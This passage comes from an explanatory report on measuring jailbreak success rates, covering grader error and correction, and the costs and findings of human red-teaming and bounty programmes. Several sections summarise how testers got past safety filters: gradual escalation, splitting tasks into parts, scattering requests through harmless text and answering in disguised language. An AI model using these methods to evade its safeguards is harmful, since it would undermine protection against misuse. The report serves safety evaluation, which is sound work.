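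The lowest compliance figures came from using small models as graders, which testers like because they run free on one GPU. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama 3.1 8B labelled none as compliant, while the five larger graders labelled 7% to 20% as compliant. Its labels still matched the reference grader's on 78% of the answers because most were plain refusals. The small graders mostly labelled harmful instructions as evasion, especially when they appeared in a story or a historical account. Bin Safi's explanation is that the grading instructions listed fiction as a sign of evasion and the small models relied on that cue, but the study didn't test this directly.

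The rules for borderline answers also affect the results. For example, if someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the answer could be labelled a refusal or an evasion. Bin Safi chose evasion after the labelling had begun, which raised one grader's non-refusal rate by 8.9 percentage points. Together with two later decisions, this raised the rate by 16.3 points. The compliance rate barely changed, which is a good reason to report compliance as the main result.

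A model can comply with a harmful request without giving usable help. Timm and colleagues required enough detail for a specialist to check the answer, but didn't have specialists check it. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) counted malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run, as long as the model had evidently tried to comply. ASRs based on such rules measure how often the safeguards failed. Experts would still need to assess how much the answers would help an attacker.

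### Choosing a grader

| Grader | Cost and speed | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | Almost free and instant | Counts evasive or garbled answers as successes; misses answers that refuse first and then help |
| Trained classifier | Cheap and fast on the tester's own GPU | Unreliable on answers unlike its training examples |
| Language model, single verdict | Often under a cent and a few seconds per answer | Accepts answers that only look compliant |
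| Language model with a rubric | More computing per answer, plus the work of writing the rubric | Misses partial help or help the rubric didn't anticipate |
| Human expert | Minutes per answer at a specialist's rate | Disagrees with other experts on borderline answers |

Mu compared six automated graders on two sets of answers that people had labelled, using the same language model for the five graders that needed one. JADES, which splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each, was the best. On one set of 400 answers, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed jailbreaks as successes. StrongReject, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, agreed 89.5% of the time, and HarmBench's trained classifier agreed 88.3% of the time. This set may favour JADES because the same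 people created both, but JADES also came first on the other set.

The other set contained 330 answers, none of them refusals. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people on 85.5% of them. But a grader that labeled every answer a failure would have agreed on 78%, because only 73 of the answers were real successes. More than a third of the successes that JailbreakBench's grader reported were false.

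Keyword rules are still common. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports an ASR for each. About four-fifths of its built-in graders are rules. The researchers regraded about 23,000 answers with a language model, Grok 4.1. Its verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six categories.

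A third model, GPT-5.2, then served as the reference for those 22 categories. Garak's own graders agreed with it 72% of the time, and Grok agreed with it 89% of the time. Garak's graders still did better in four categories, and a rule is hard to improve on when success means producing an exact string. Switching to Grok only in the 17 categories where it helped most gave slightly higher accuracy than switching everywhere. Switching everywhere added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

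Erez and colleagues conclude that grader error can make a reported ASR up to 33 percentage points too high or too low. This is a worst case, because Grok and the reference disagreed on 33% of answers and the calculation treats all of those disagreements as possible errors in the same direction. If a grader wrongly counts 18% of answers as successes and misses successes in another 15%, it also disagrees with the reference on 33%, but its ASR is only 3 points too high. The reference is itself a model, although it matched a human labeller on 93% of 200 answers. Several of Garak's categories test for faults other than giving harmful help, such as recommending software packages that don't exist.

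### How errors change the measured rate

A yes/no grader has a true positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes it catches, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Timm and colleagues measured both for their three-score grader on 600 answers labelled by their own red-teamers. The grader caught 188 of the 246 real successes, so its TPR was 76.4%. It wrongly counted 8 of the 354 failures as successes, so its FPR was 2.3%.

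Suppose a tester uses this grader on 1,000 answers, of which 1% are real successes. The grader catches about 7.6 of the 10 successes and wrongly marks about 22.4 of the 990 failures as successes. The tester therefore counts 30 successes and reports an ASR of 3%, three times the true rate. About three-quarters of the reported successes are false.

The same reasoning works for any true rate, α. Real successes make up a share α of the answers, and the grader counts a fraction TPR of them. Failures make up the remaining 1 − α, and it counts a fraction FPR of those. Chouldechova and colleagues write the total as:

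observed ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

| True rate | Observed with FAR.AI's error rates |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 39.3% |
| 100% | 76.4% |

The grader's errors raise the measured success rate when the true rate is low and reduce it when the true rate is high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two kinds of error cancel when the true rate equals FPR ÷ (FPR + the share of successes missed), which is about 9% for this grader. Below that rate, false positives outnumber missed successes, so a very safe model tends to look less safe than it is.

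In biology, the grader missed 33% of real successes (bottom row of the table). At that miss rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below FAR.AI's 75% threshold for universal jailbreaks. The grader may do better on a very strong attack, whose answers are likely to be fuller and more explicit, but Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than their grader found.

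### Inverting the formula

Solving the equation for α gives the correction:

true rate = (observed ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. With FAR.AI's error rates, an observed rate of 20% becomes (0.200 − 0.023) ÷ (0.764 − 0.023), or 24%, and an observed rate of 3% becomes 1%. An observed rate of 1% gives a negative number, which can happen by chance or because the grader's FPR was lower in this test than in the validation sample. The tester should report a negative result as zero, with an interval.

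The interval has to include the uncertainty in the error rates. Lee and colleagues' formula for the standard error is:

standard error = √(A + B + C) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

- A = observed × (1 − observed) ÷ the number of answers in the test
- B = (1 − α)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ the number of labelled failures
- C = α² × TPR × (1 − TPR) ÷ the number of labelled successes

They also make small adjustments for low counts. For an observed 3% in 1,000 independent answers, with FAR.AI's 354 labelled failures and 246 labelled successes, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 3.5%. Unlimited test answers would lower the upper end only to about 3%, because B would stay the same. When successes are rare, C is tiny and B contributes most of the uncertainty, so most of the labelling should go to failures. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot with about ten labelled answers of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels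 according to which error rate adds more uncertainty.

FAR.AI's error rates also depend on how the sample was drawn. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of the 600 answers so that their grader had marked about half as successes. Where successes are rarer, this sample overstates the FPR and understates the share of successes missed. They drew the other 200 at random from the answers of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two models on which jailbreaks rarely succeeded. The grader wrongly marked 2 of those answers (1%) as successes. None of the 200 was a real success, so the share of successes the grader would miss on these two models is unknown.

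The human labels also contain errors, although two people at FAR.AI mostly agreed when they labelled the same answers. Reviewers later relabelled all 84 answers on which the grader and the first label differed, without seeing either verdict, and sided with the grader on 18. This lowered the grader's estimated false positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and its miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. But the reviewers didn't revise any label that matched the grader's, so the review could only lower these estimates.

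No correction can make up for a grader that barely distinguishes successes from failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the formula becomes unstable when TPR − FPR is small, because it divides by that difference. In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, the grader reported no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. When a grader reports none, the formula returns zero or less whatever the true rate is. Llama 3.1 8B graded 900 answers and found no compliance, which is just as uninformative.

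### False positives over many tries

Even very rare false positives add up when a tester repeats each request, as the earlier example with 10,000 tries showed. With an FPR of 2.3% and independent grader errors, a model that never complied would appear broken on about 90% of requests after just 100 tries each (1 − 0.977^100, by the any-of-k formula).

Real grading errors are correlated, because answers to the same request resemble one another and a grader tends to make the same mistake on similar answers. Suppose the grader wrongly counts 46% of the answers to one request in twenty and none of the others. Its overall FPR is still 2.3%, but after 100 tries only 5% of requests appear broken. FAR.AI's errors did cluster, with five of the eight false positives in chemistry, where the FPR was 7.6%, and none in biology or cyber. A tester therefore can't get a sound correction by putting an average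 FPR into the any-of-k formula.

Missed successes also cluster by type of attack. Bin Safi's reference grader labelled 26 answers to attacks with a fictional framing as compliant, and Llama 3.1 8B labelled none of those 26 as compliant. Sending those requests more often would produce more compliant answers that Llama 3.1 8B misses.

Schwinn and colleagues measured how false positives affect the reported success of published attacks. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models using 100 HarmBench requests, then had people label 6,642 answers that an automated grader had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of them harmful, about 22%, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request, which gives it up to 10,000 chances of a false positive. On one model, it had the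 highest reported ASR of the attacks compared, but it came last when the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged answers that people judged harmful.

They then ran four safety graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Average accuracy was little better than chance. That figure understates accuracy on a whole test, because one grader had already flagged all the labelled answers as harmful, which removed the easy refusals. But it is a fair warning about the answers counted in a reported ASR, since a grader has flagged those too.

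A panel of graders does not reliably correct the errors of individual graders. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. In Erez and colleagues' study, a majority vote of three models was 88.1% accurate, slightly worse than the best of the three alone.

Schwinn and colleagues released two collections in response. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests whose answers the graders judged most accurately, which raised average accuracy from 57% to 70%. JudgeStressTest, for testing new graders, contains 971 answers that at most one of the four graders judged correctly. ReliableBench makes an ASR more trustworthy but changes what it measures, because it is more likely to exclude harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

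### Random verdicts on the same answer

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much a grader's changing verdicts affect the ASR, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if the grader returned ten harmful verdicts in a row. This cut the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with using a single verdict, across 11 combinations of attack, model and grader. The drop disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to zero, so the grader's randomness had caused all of it. The drop was much larger at a temperature of 1. For one attack, Crescendo, the ten-verdict ASR was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at 1.

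Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that single verdicts inflate the ASR, but the drop alone doesn't show this, because requiring ten harmful verdicts also discards real successes. If a grader recognises a harmful answer 90% of the time on each call, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Without human labels, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from correcting errors rather than discarding real successes. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because at least some of the results rest on ten requests, although an appendix gives the number as 1,000.

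Setting the grader's temperature to zero is sensible because it makes regrading repeatable, but a grader that is wrong about an answer will then be wrong every time. Similarly, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that language-model graders were fairly robust to small changes on two safety benchmarks, one of them HarmBench. This is evidence that the graders are consistent, but weaker evidence that they grade unusual jailbroken answers accurately.

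Repeated verdicts are more useful for finding answers that a person should read. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person labelled 341 answers on which a grader's five verdicts had split, and agreed with the grader on only 56%. Agreement was 79% on 80 answers with unanimous verdicts. Since the person still disagreed with about one in five of these, a tester should have someone check a sample of unanimous verdicts too.

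### How unequal errors reverse a comparison

When the same grader scores two models, its errors cancel out only if it makes the same errors on both. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models each have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports 46% for model A and 60% for model B. Those figures imply a true positive rate (TPR) of 76% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 16% on model A, and 90% and 30% on model B.

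Now suppose that model A is really the weaker of the two.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 55% | 45% |
| Real successes counted | 0.55 × 76% = 41.8% | 0.45 × 90% = 40.5% |
| Failures wrongly counted | 0.45 × 16% = 7.2% | 0.55 × 30% = 16.5% |
| Observed ASR | 49% | 57% |

The test ranks the models in the wrong order, and a larger test would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a real source of such differences. Researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed that it responded safely in a way that was rare in other models and that their graders often mistook for harm. Grading errors can also differ between attacks. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the prompt, and if these make the model ramble, a grader may mistake the rambling for a helpful answer.

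Correcting both models with the same error rates doesn't solve this. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the mix of successes and failures changes, but only if the grader's verdict depends solely on whether the answer is a success. Fiedler tested cases where that assumption fails, using exam questions with known answers instead of jailbreaks. On biology questions, one grader's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler found that applying one model's correction to another could give a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations where TPR − FPR was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

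### A grading procedure

1. Write the success standard before the test, with rulings on borderline cases. FAR.AI's five labellers first labelled the same ten answers, compared results and refined the instructions.
2. Validate the grader on a labelled sample for each model and each type of attack, taken at random from the test's own answers. The labellers should see the original request and the answer but not the grader's verdict.
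3. Report the four counts: successes caught, successes missed, failures wrongly counted and failures correctly rejected. If the grader uses several categories, publish the number of answers in each, since a category with almost no answers can reveal a grader like Llama 3.1 8B.
4. Report agreement between two human labellers, and between people and the grader, in a form that allows for chance.
5. Correct each model's ASR with its own error rates, and publish the raw and corrected figures with intervals.
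6. Have people read the answers that the grader counted as successes.

For the fourth step, most researchers use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 60% agreement because both labelled most answers as refusals. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.45, compared with 0.80 for FAR.AI's human labellers.

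The last step is often practical because successes are usually rare. Suppose the grader flags 30 of 1,000 answers. People read all 30 and confirm that 8 are successes. They also read 300 of the other 970, chosen at random, and find 1 success that the grader missed. That rate implies about 3 missed successes among the 970, for an estimated total of 11, or 1.1%. Allowing for chance in the sample of 300, the true share among these 1,000 answers is probably between 0.9% and 2.6%. This estimate doesn't rely on error rates measured on any other model or attack.

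For an any-of-k rate, the reader needs to confirm only one success per request. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request instead of stopping at the first, so that one false positive doesn't decide the result. At two minutes per answer, one person would need 11 hours to check the 330 answers in the example. Technical answers that need a chemist or a biologist would take longer and cost more.

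## What human red-teaming costs and what it finds

Experts who grade answers are expensive, and experts who attack the model cost more, because they may work for weeks and find nothing. Developers and governments still hire them, because skilled people often break safeguards that automated tests have not. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's fixed attacks found no universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Yet OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that experts from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of tests, often within hours. The comparison favours the experts, because they could see how the safeguards classified each attempt and they started before OpenAI had worked on the weaknesses they reported.

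### What people do that a fixed list can't

People can adapt their attacks, for example by guessing which safeguard caused a refusal and looking for a way around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic bounty programme in which some participants escalated gradually over a long conversation. Others split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts or used other language models to help develop attacks.

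People also combine ideas. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two weaknesses that later testing exposed in Anthropic's filters, which at the time checked inputs and outputs separately. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text and have the model answer in disguised language that made little sense without the question. Together, the two tricks could get past both filters. Anthropic then built a single filter that checks the answer alongside the question.

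A skilled tester can also recognise a dangerous answer that looks harmless on its own. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how testers at Scale AI, a company that sells red-teaming, score the whole conversation. If three partial answers add up to a working attack tool, they count the model as having supplied it. A grader that saw one answer at a time might pass all three.

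Human red-teamers sometimes find faults outside the model and its filters. One report in Anthropic's programme looked like a universal jailbreak until staff traced it to the server software. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer, a fault that testing the filter alone would have missed.

### What the money pays for

Recruitment takes more effort than the final number of testers suggests. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Only about 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times.

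People who are good at jailbreaking may not know chemistry, so a programme often needs both jailbreakers and chemists. Some questions about weapons touch on classified information, and only people with security clearance can judge the answers. Clearance can take months, so a company can't hire them at short notice. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by choosing target questions that were safe to share with outsiders.

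Developers can pay testers by the hour or offer bounties for results. Anthropic's 2025 bounty programme paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour, which specialists would rarely accept as a wage. Bounties are cheap for the developer because participants bear the risk of finding nothing.

Reviewing the findings afterwards takes a lot of work. A single report can contain ten long technical answers, and a reviewer has to decide whether each one is accurate and whether it answers the harmful question. Jailbreaks can make a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. Oathout and colleagues have reviewers rate the request before they read the answer, because a request looks more malicious when its answer is dangerous than when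 it is harmless.

The material can also harm the testers. Testers who get a model to describe torture, suicide or child abuse have to read what it writes, often for days. A responsible budget includes breaks, counselling and enough staff that any tester can stop.

### Anthropic's bounty programmes

The 2025 programme gave participants ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all of them. Anthropic accepted an answer if it scored at least half as many points on a checklist as the average answer from a model without safety training. Participants could usually submit once, learn which answers had passed and try again.

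Participants filed 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report had answers to more than five questions, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports.

The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others produced answers that scored points through their great length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers target a system's weakest part, which here was the grading checklist. The system was also too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service.

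Cunningham and colleagues report on four later systems that real customers could use. They offered maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000 and set eight questions. A finding counted as "high-risk" if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of them, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Findings per 100,000 attempts | Answered all eight questions |
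|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Single combined filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The system in the first row used the same general design as the 2025 prototype, but with settings that refused under 0.1% of ordinary traffic. Participants broke it completely four times. The thousands of hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak in 2025 were on a much stricter system, so a buyer who applied that result to the usable version would have been badly misled.

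Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. Its discovery rate was about a quarter of the first system's, but that rate is based on a single finding. If the two systems were equally easy to break and findings arrived independently, the final system would still have had at most one of the 14 total findings about 15% of the time, because it received fewer attempts.

The zero for the two-stage filter covers only the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

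### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

AISI uses a small team of specialists and records how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. In April 2026, they found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including in long agent tasks.

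The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives older figures for two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the earlier system, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took over seven hours and required a new method. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of the report, and it expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack.

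These times depend heavily on the subject. Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The seven hours for the older system and the six for GPT-5.5 don't show a decline, since one concerns biology and the other hacking.

The time an expert takes to find a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a count of bounty reports, because AISI knows who did the work and how well the attack performed. But each figure describes one search by one team, and a lucky early guess could have reduced seven hours to one.

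### Prize contests

Contests reach people recruiters would not think to contact. In October 2026, Gray Swan, a security company that runs public jailbreak contests, launched one with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The contest tests prompt injection against AI agents rather than requests for harmful help.

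A lawyer from Melbourne performed best on Gray Swan's original platform. About 15,000 people have joined the community's chat channel, but the company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did in 2024. The company has responded by offering beginners' challenges and training certificates. For sensitive work, it runs private contests in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

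### Why the counts resist statistics

Nobody has a list of all potential attackers, so a tester cannot draw attempts from a defined population, as the earlier calculations assumed. Volunteers for a bounty differ from criminals and government specialists, and the result can depend as much on who the testers are as on how long they work. According to the website HEAL Security, Anthropic's bounty for its Claude Fable 5 model produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. CNAS reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours, though it was not necessarily universal.

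Testers also get better with experience. OpenAI works with the same outside organisations across many launches so that they can build up knowledge of its safeguards. This helps them find weaknesses, but if they break the next model faster, the reason may be a weaker model or more skilled testers.

Effort is also hard to measure. Sharma and colleagues divided the usage logs into fixed blocks of time and counted every block in which a participant was active. They then calibrated the totals against participants' own reports. They paid $50 per report and just under $3,000 in all, so they had fewer than 60 reports. Their 90% interval for the total is 3,242 to 7,417 hours, and they warn that self-reports may make the estimate too high.

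Counting attempts doesn't solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the programme's prompts on a model with no safety training. Only about 16% produced an answer that passed the grading, probably because participants had altered the questions to get them past the filters. So most attempts would have failed even without safeguards.

A small share of the work produces most of the serious findings. For example, nine of Anthropic's 113 reports were strong. The result can change completely if one gifted tester is absent.

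Payment rules also affect the count. For their last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues raised the top prize to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions and stopped deducting attempts from participants' credits. Free attempts can lower the number of findings per attempt, and smaller rewards for partial attacks can discourage people from reporting them. The bigger prize and the new sample questions and checklists should have had the opposite effect. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions. In the 2025 programme, over 30 reports contained a successful attack on the easiest question and only four contained one on the hardest, so changing the questions alone could change the discovery rate substantially.

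The definition of a finding can also change between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations found no qualifying jailbreak. To qualify, an attack had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model capable enough to carry it out. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6. But the card doesn't give the hours these organisations worked, so readers can't calculate a rate from their result.

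### Time to the first success

Hours are still the most useful record of effort, provided the analysis includes the testers who failed. For example, if ten testers attack a system and each stops after finding a first universal jailbreak or giving up, the analysis should include the hours of all ten.

| Testers | Hours each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | Gave up |
| 1 | 30 | Succeeded |
| 3 | 50 | Gave up |
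| 1 | 80 | Succeeded |
| 1 | 100 | Gave up |

The two successes took 55 hours on average, but that average excludes the 290 hours spent by the eight people who found nothing. Statisticians call such unfinished times censored. A tester who gave up after 50 hours would have needed an unknown number of additional hours to succeed.

The simplest way to include censored times is to assume that every hour of work has the same chance of success. The estimated rate is then the number of successes divided by all the hours worked, here 2 ÷ 400, or one per 200 hours.

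With no successes, the same assumption gives an upper bound. If the rate is λ per hour, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is e^(−λT), and the rule of three applies with hours in place of tries:

λ = 3 ÷ T

Anthropic's final system withstood roughly 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, which puts the upper bound on the rate of such jailbreaks at 3 ÷ 1,700, or about one per 570 hours. This bound is weak, because at that rate 100 attackers working 40 hours each would find about seven universal jailbreaks.

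Cunningham and colleagues report that the one high-risk finding for the same system took 30 hours to discover. That figure covers only one successful tester's time, out of 1,736 hours in total. Assuming a constant rate, the 95% interval for the rate of high-risk findings runs from about one per 310 hours to one per 69,000 hours.

The assumption is rarely true, mainly because testers differ so much in skill. In a group of 170 people who work ten hours each, 1,700 hours in all, suppose five are skilled enough to succeed once per 50 hours on average and the rest have no chance. The five work only 50 hours between them, so the whole group finds nothing 37% of the time. When that happens, an outsider who applied the bound of one success per 570 hours would give an attacker with 100 hours at most a 16% chance. If that attacker is as skilled as the five, the real chance is 86%.

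The rate at which testers find jailbreaks also changes as they work. A tester may need 20 hours to learn how the filters behave, in which case results from 170 people working ten hours each would be almost useless for predicting what one person would find in 100 hours. Later, the rate may fall as the tester runs out of ideas. It can also jump for everyone when somebody publishes a method, or drop when the developer fixes a weakness during the test.

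The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, lets the success rate vary over time. Each time a tester succeeds, the estimated share still unsuccessful is updated using only the testers still working. In the example, six testers were still working at 30 hours and one succeeded, so the share fell to five-sixths. Two were still working at 80 hours and one succeeded, so it halved to about 42%. The method estimates that 58% of testers would succeed within 80 hours if they all kept going, compared with 33% under a constant rate.

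This estimate assumes that the testers who gave up had the same prospects as those who continued, but people often quit because they are getting nowhere. It also relies on just two testers at the 80-hour mark. Still, readers can check for both problems if a programme publishes each tester's hours, outcome and reason for stopping rather than only a single total.

### A worked budget

The following budget is for eight paid experts who each spend 80 hours attacking one model. All the prices are assumptions. The number of attempts is based on the rate in Anthropic's final programme, which had 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. That is almost two a minute, so some participants were probably using scripts.

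| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and vetting | 24 candidates, 4 staff hours each at $100 | $9,600 |
| Briefing and practice | 8 testers, 10 hours each at $150 | $12,000 |
| Attacking the model | 8 testers, 80 hours each at $150 | $96,000 |
| Model use | 73,000 attempts at 3 cents | $2,200 |
| Review of findings | 40 reports of 8 answers, two specialists, 20 minutes per answer at $200 an hour | $42,700 |
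| Coordination and support for testers | 200 staff hours at $100 | $20,000 |
| Total | | $182,500 |

The developer should also set aside perhaps $35,000 as a bonus for a universal jailbreak. Just over half of the total pays for attacking the model, and almost a quarter pays for reading the results. Model use is a tiny part of the total, though it would be one of the main costs of an automated test.

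If the eight experts find no universal jailbreak in their 640 hours, the constant-rate bound is about one per 210 hours. To lower it to one per 570 hours, the same people would have to work 1,700 hours. If review, coordination and model use grow in proportion, the total cost rises to about $450,000. A bounty programme that paid what Anthropic's did in 2025 would get 1,700 hours for about $34,000 in payouts, plus review and staff time. However, the developer couldn't decide which participants put in those hours.

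Extra money may be better spent on new red-teamers than on more hours from the same eight. A second team that doesn't know what the first one tried gives a more independent check, though recruiting and briefing it adds to the cost.

### Discovery as the purpose

Human red-teaming exists to find weaknesses so that the developer can fix them, so a red-teamer could fairly object that these calculations judge it by the wrong standard. OpenAI gives this reason for showing trusted testers internal information that real attackers lack, such as the reasoning of the model that monitors answers. That access makes the test much less like an ordinary attack but much better at finding weaknesses. Choosing the best testers, letting them share notes and fixing weaknesses along the way also help the search, and in doing so make any statistical estimate from the results unreliable.

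On that view, $182,500 is well spent if it turns up one serious weakness that the developer can fix before criminals find it. Anthropic, for example, changed its filter design after learning that separate filters had a common blind spot, and it didn't need an exact discovery rate to make that decision.

The objection is right about how to run a red-teaming programme, but developers also use the results as measurements. Cunningham and colleagues rank their four systems by discovery rate and conclude that the last is the most robust. When a company offers hours of testing without a jailbreak as evidence of safety, readers can reasonably ask who the testers were, what they were paid for and how many of them were skilled.

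A fix may stop only the exact attack that testers reported. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each of AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, but AISI expects that more testing would find similar ones. A developer can check a fix by asking the same testers to get around it and recording how long they take.

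## Making a limited budget go further with automated attacks and staged screening

Model use accounted for only about 1% of the human red-teaming budget above. In an automated test, software assembles the attacks and grades the answers, so calls to the target model become one of the main costs. A tester can cut that cost by dropping attacks that look unpromising after a few calls. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, published in July 2026, shows how much this saves and what it can miss.

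### Building the pool of attacks

Most of the 67 building blocks that Timm and colleagues used came from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Every attack contains one of 23 blocks that carry the harmful request. The tester can then include any of 21 additions, apply at most one of 17 changes to the form of the text, and add one of 6 fixed follow-up messages. The 21 additions alone allow about 2.1 million (2^21) combinations, so the total exceeds 100 million even without the invalid ones.

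There are 1,000 random attacks and 500 from an experienced red-teamer, who chose blocks that tend to work. Both sets cover the 23 blocks that carry the request roughly evenly, so no single idea dominates.

Timm and colleagues also sent all 360 requests without any attack, ten times each. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one request, and Claude Fable 5 for none. This control run costs little, and without it a tester can't tell how much of the success rate is due to the attacks.

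### Three stages

A full test on four models would have taken 2.16 million runs, so FAR.AI first tried each attack on a few requests and used more requests only for the attacks that did well.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | all 72 | 54 |

The first stage used 40 requests, eight from each of the five domains, so it took 1,500 × 40 × 4 = 240,000 runs, a ninth of the full test. Each combination of attack, model and domain then advanced or dropped out separately, so an attack could advance for chemistry on Grok and drop out everywhere else.

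There were 30,000 such combinations. Suppose 2,000 passed the first stage and 1,000 the second. The later stages would add 48,000 and 72,000 runs, bringing the total to 360,000, a sixth of the runs in the full test.

Small samples make mistakes. If the requests behave like independent draws from their domain, the chance that an attack passes each stage is:

| True success rate | Passes 4 of 8 | Passes 12 of 24 | Passes 54 of 72 |
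|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 64% | 58% | almost 0 |
| 75% | 97% | 99.8% | 56% |
| 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

The screen of eight therefore wrongly discards just under 3% of attacks that work on exactly 75% of requests, and almost none of the stronger ones. It discards so few because the pass mark is only half. If the first stage had required 6 of 8, the same 75% as the last stage, it would have discarded 32% of those attacks. The low mark also lets through many mediocre attacks, which the second stage has to remove.

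These figures are a little optimistic. The screen tested all 1,500 attacks on the same eight requests in each domain, so if those eight were unusually hard, it would have discarded many good attacks at once. Grading errors add to the losses. In biology, the grader missed a third of real successes, so an attack with a true success rate of 75% would look like one with 50%, and the first stage would discard 36% of such attacks.

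A tester can estimate these losses by running the full test on a random sample of the rejected combinations. A sample of fifty would add 3,600 runs to the 240,000, an increase of 1.5%.

The last stage's 72 requests include the 32 from the first two stages, so an attack that advanced partly because those requests suited it gets credit for them again. Scoring the last stage only on the 40 unseen requests would avoid this but increase the standard error.

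### Random and expert-built attacks

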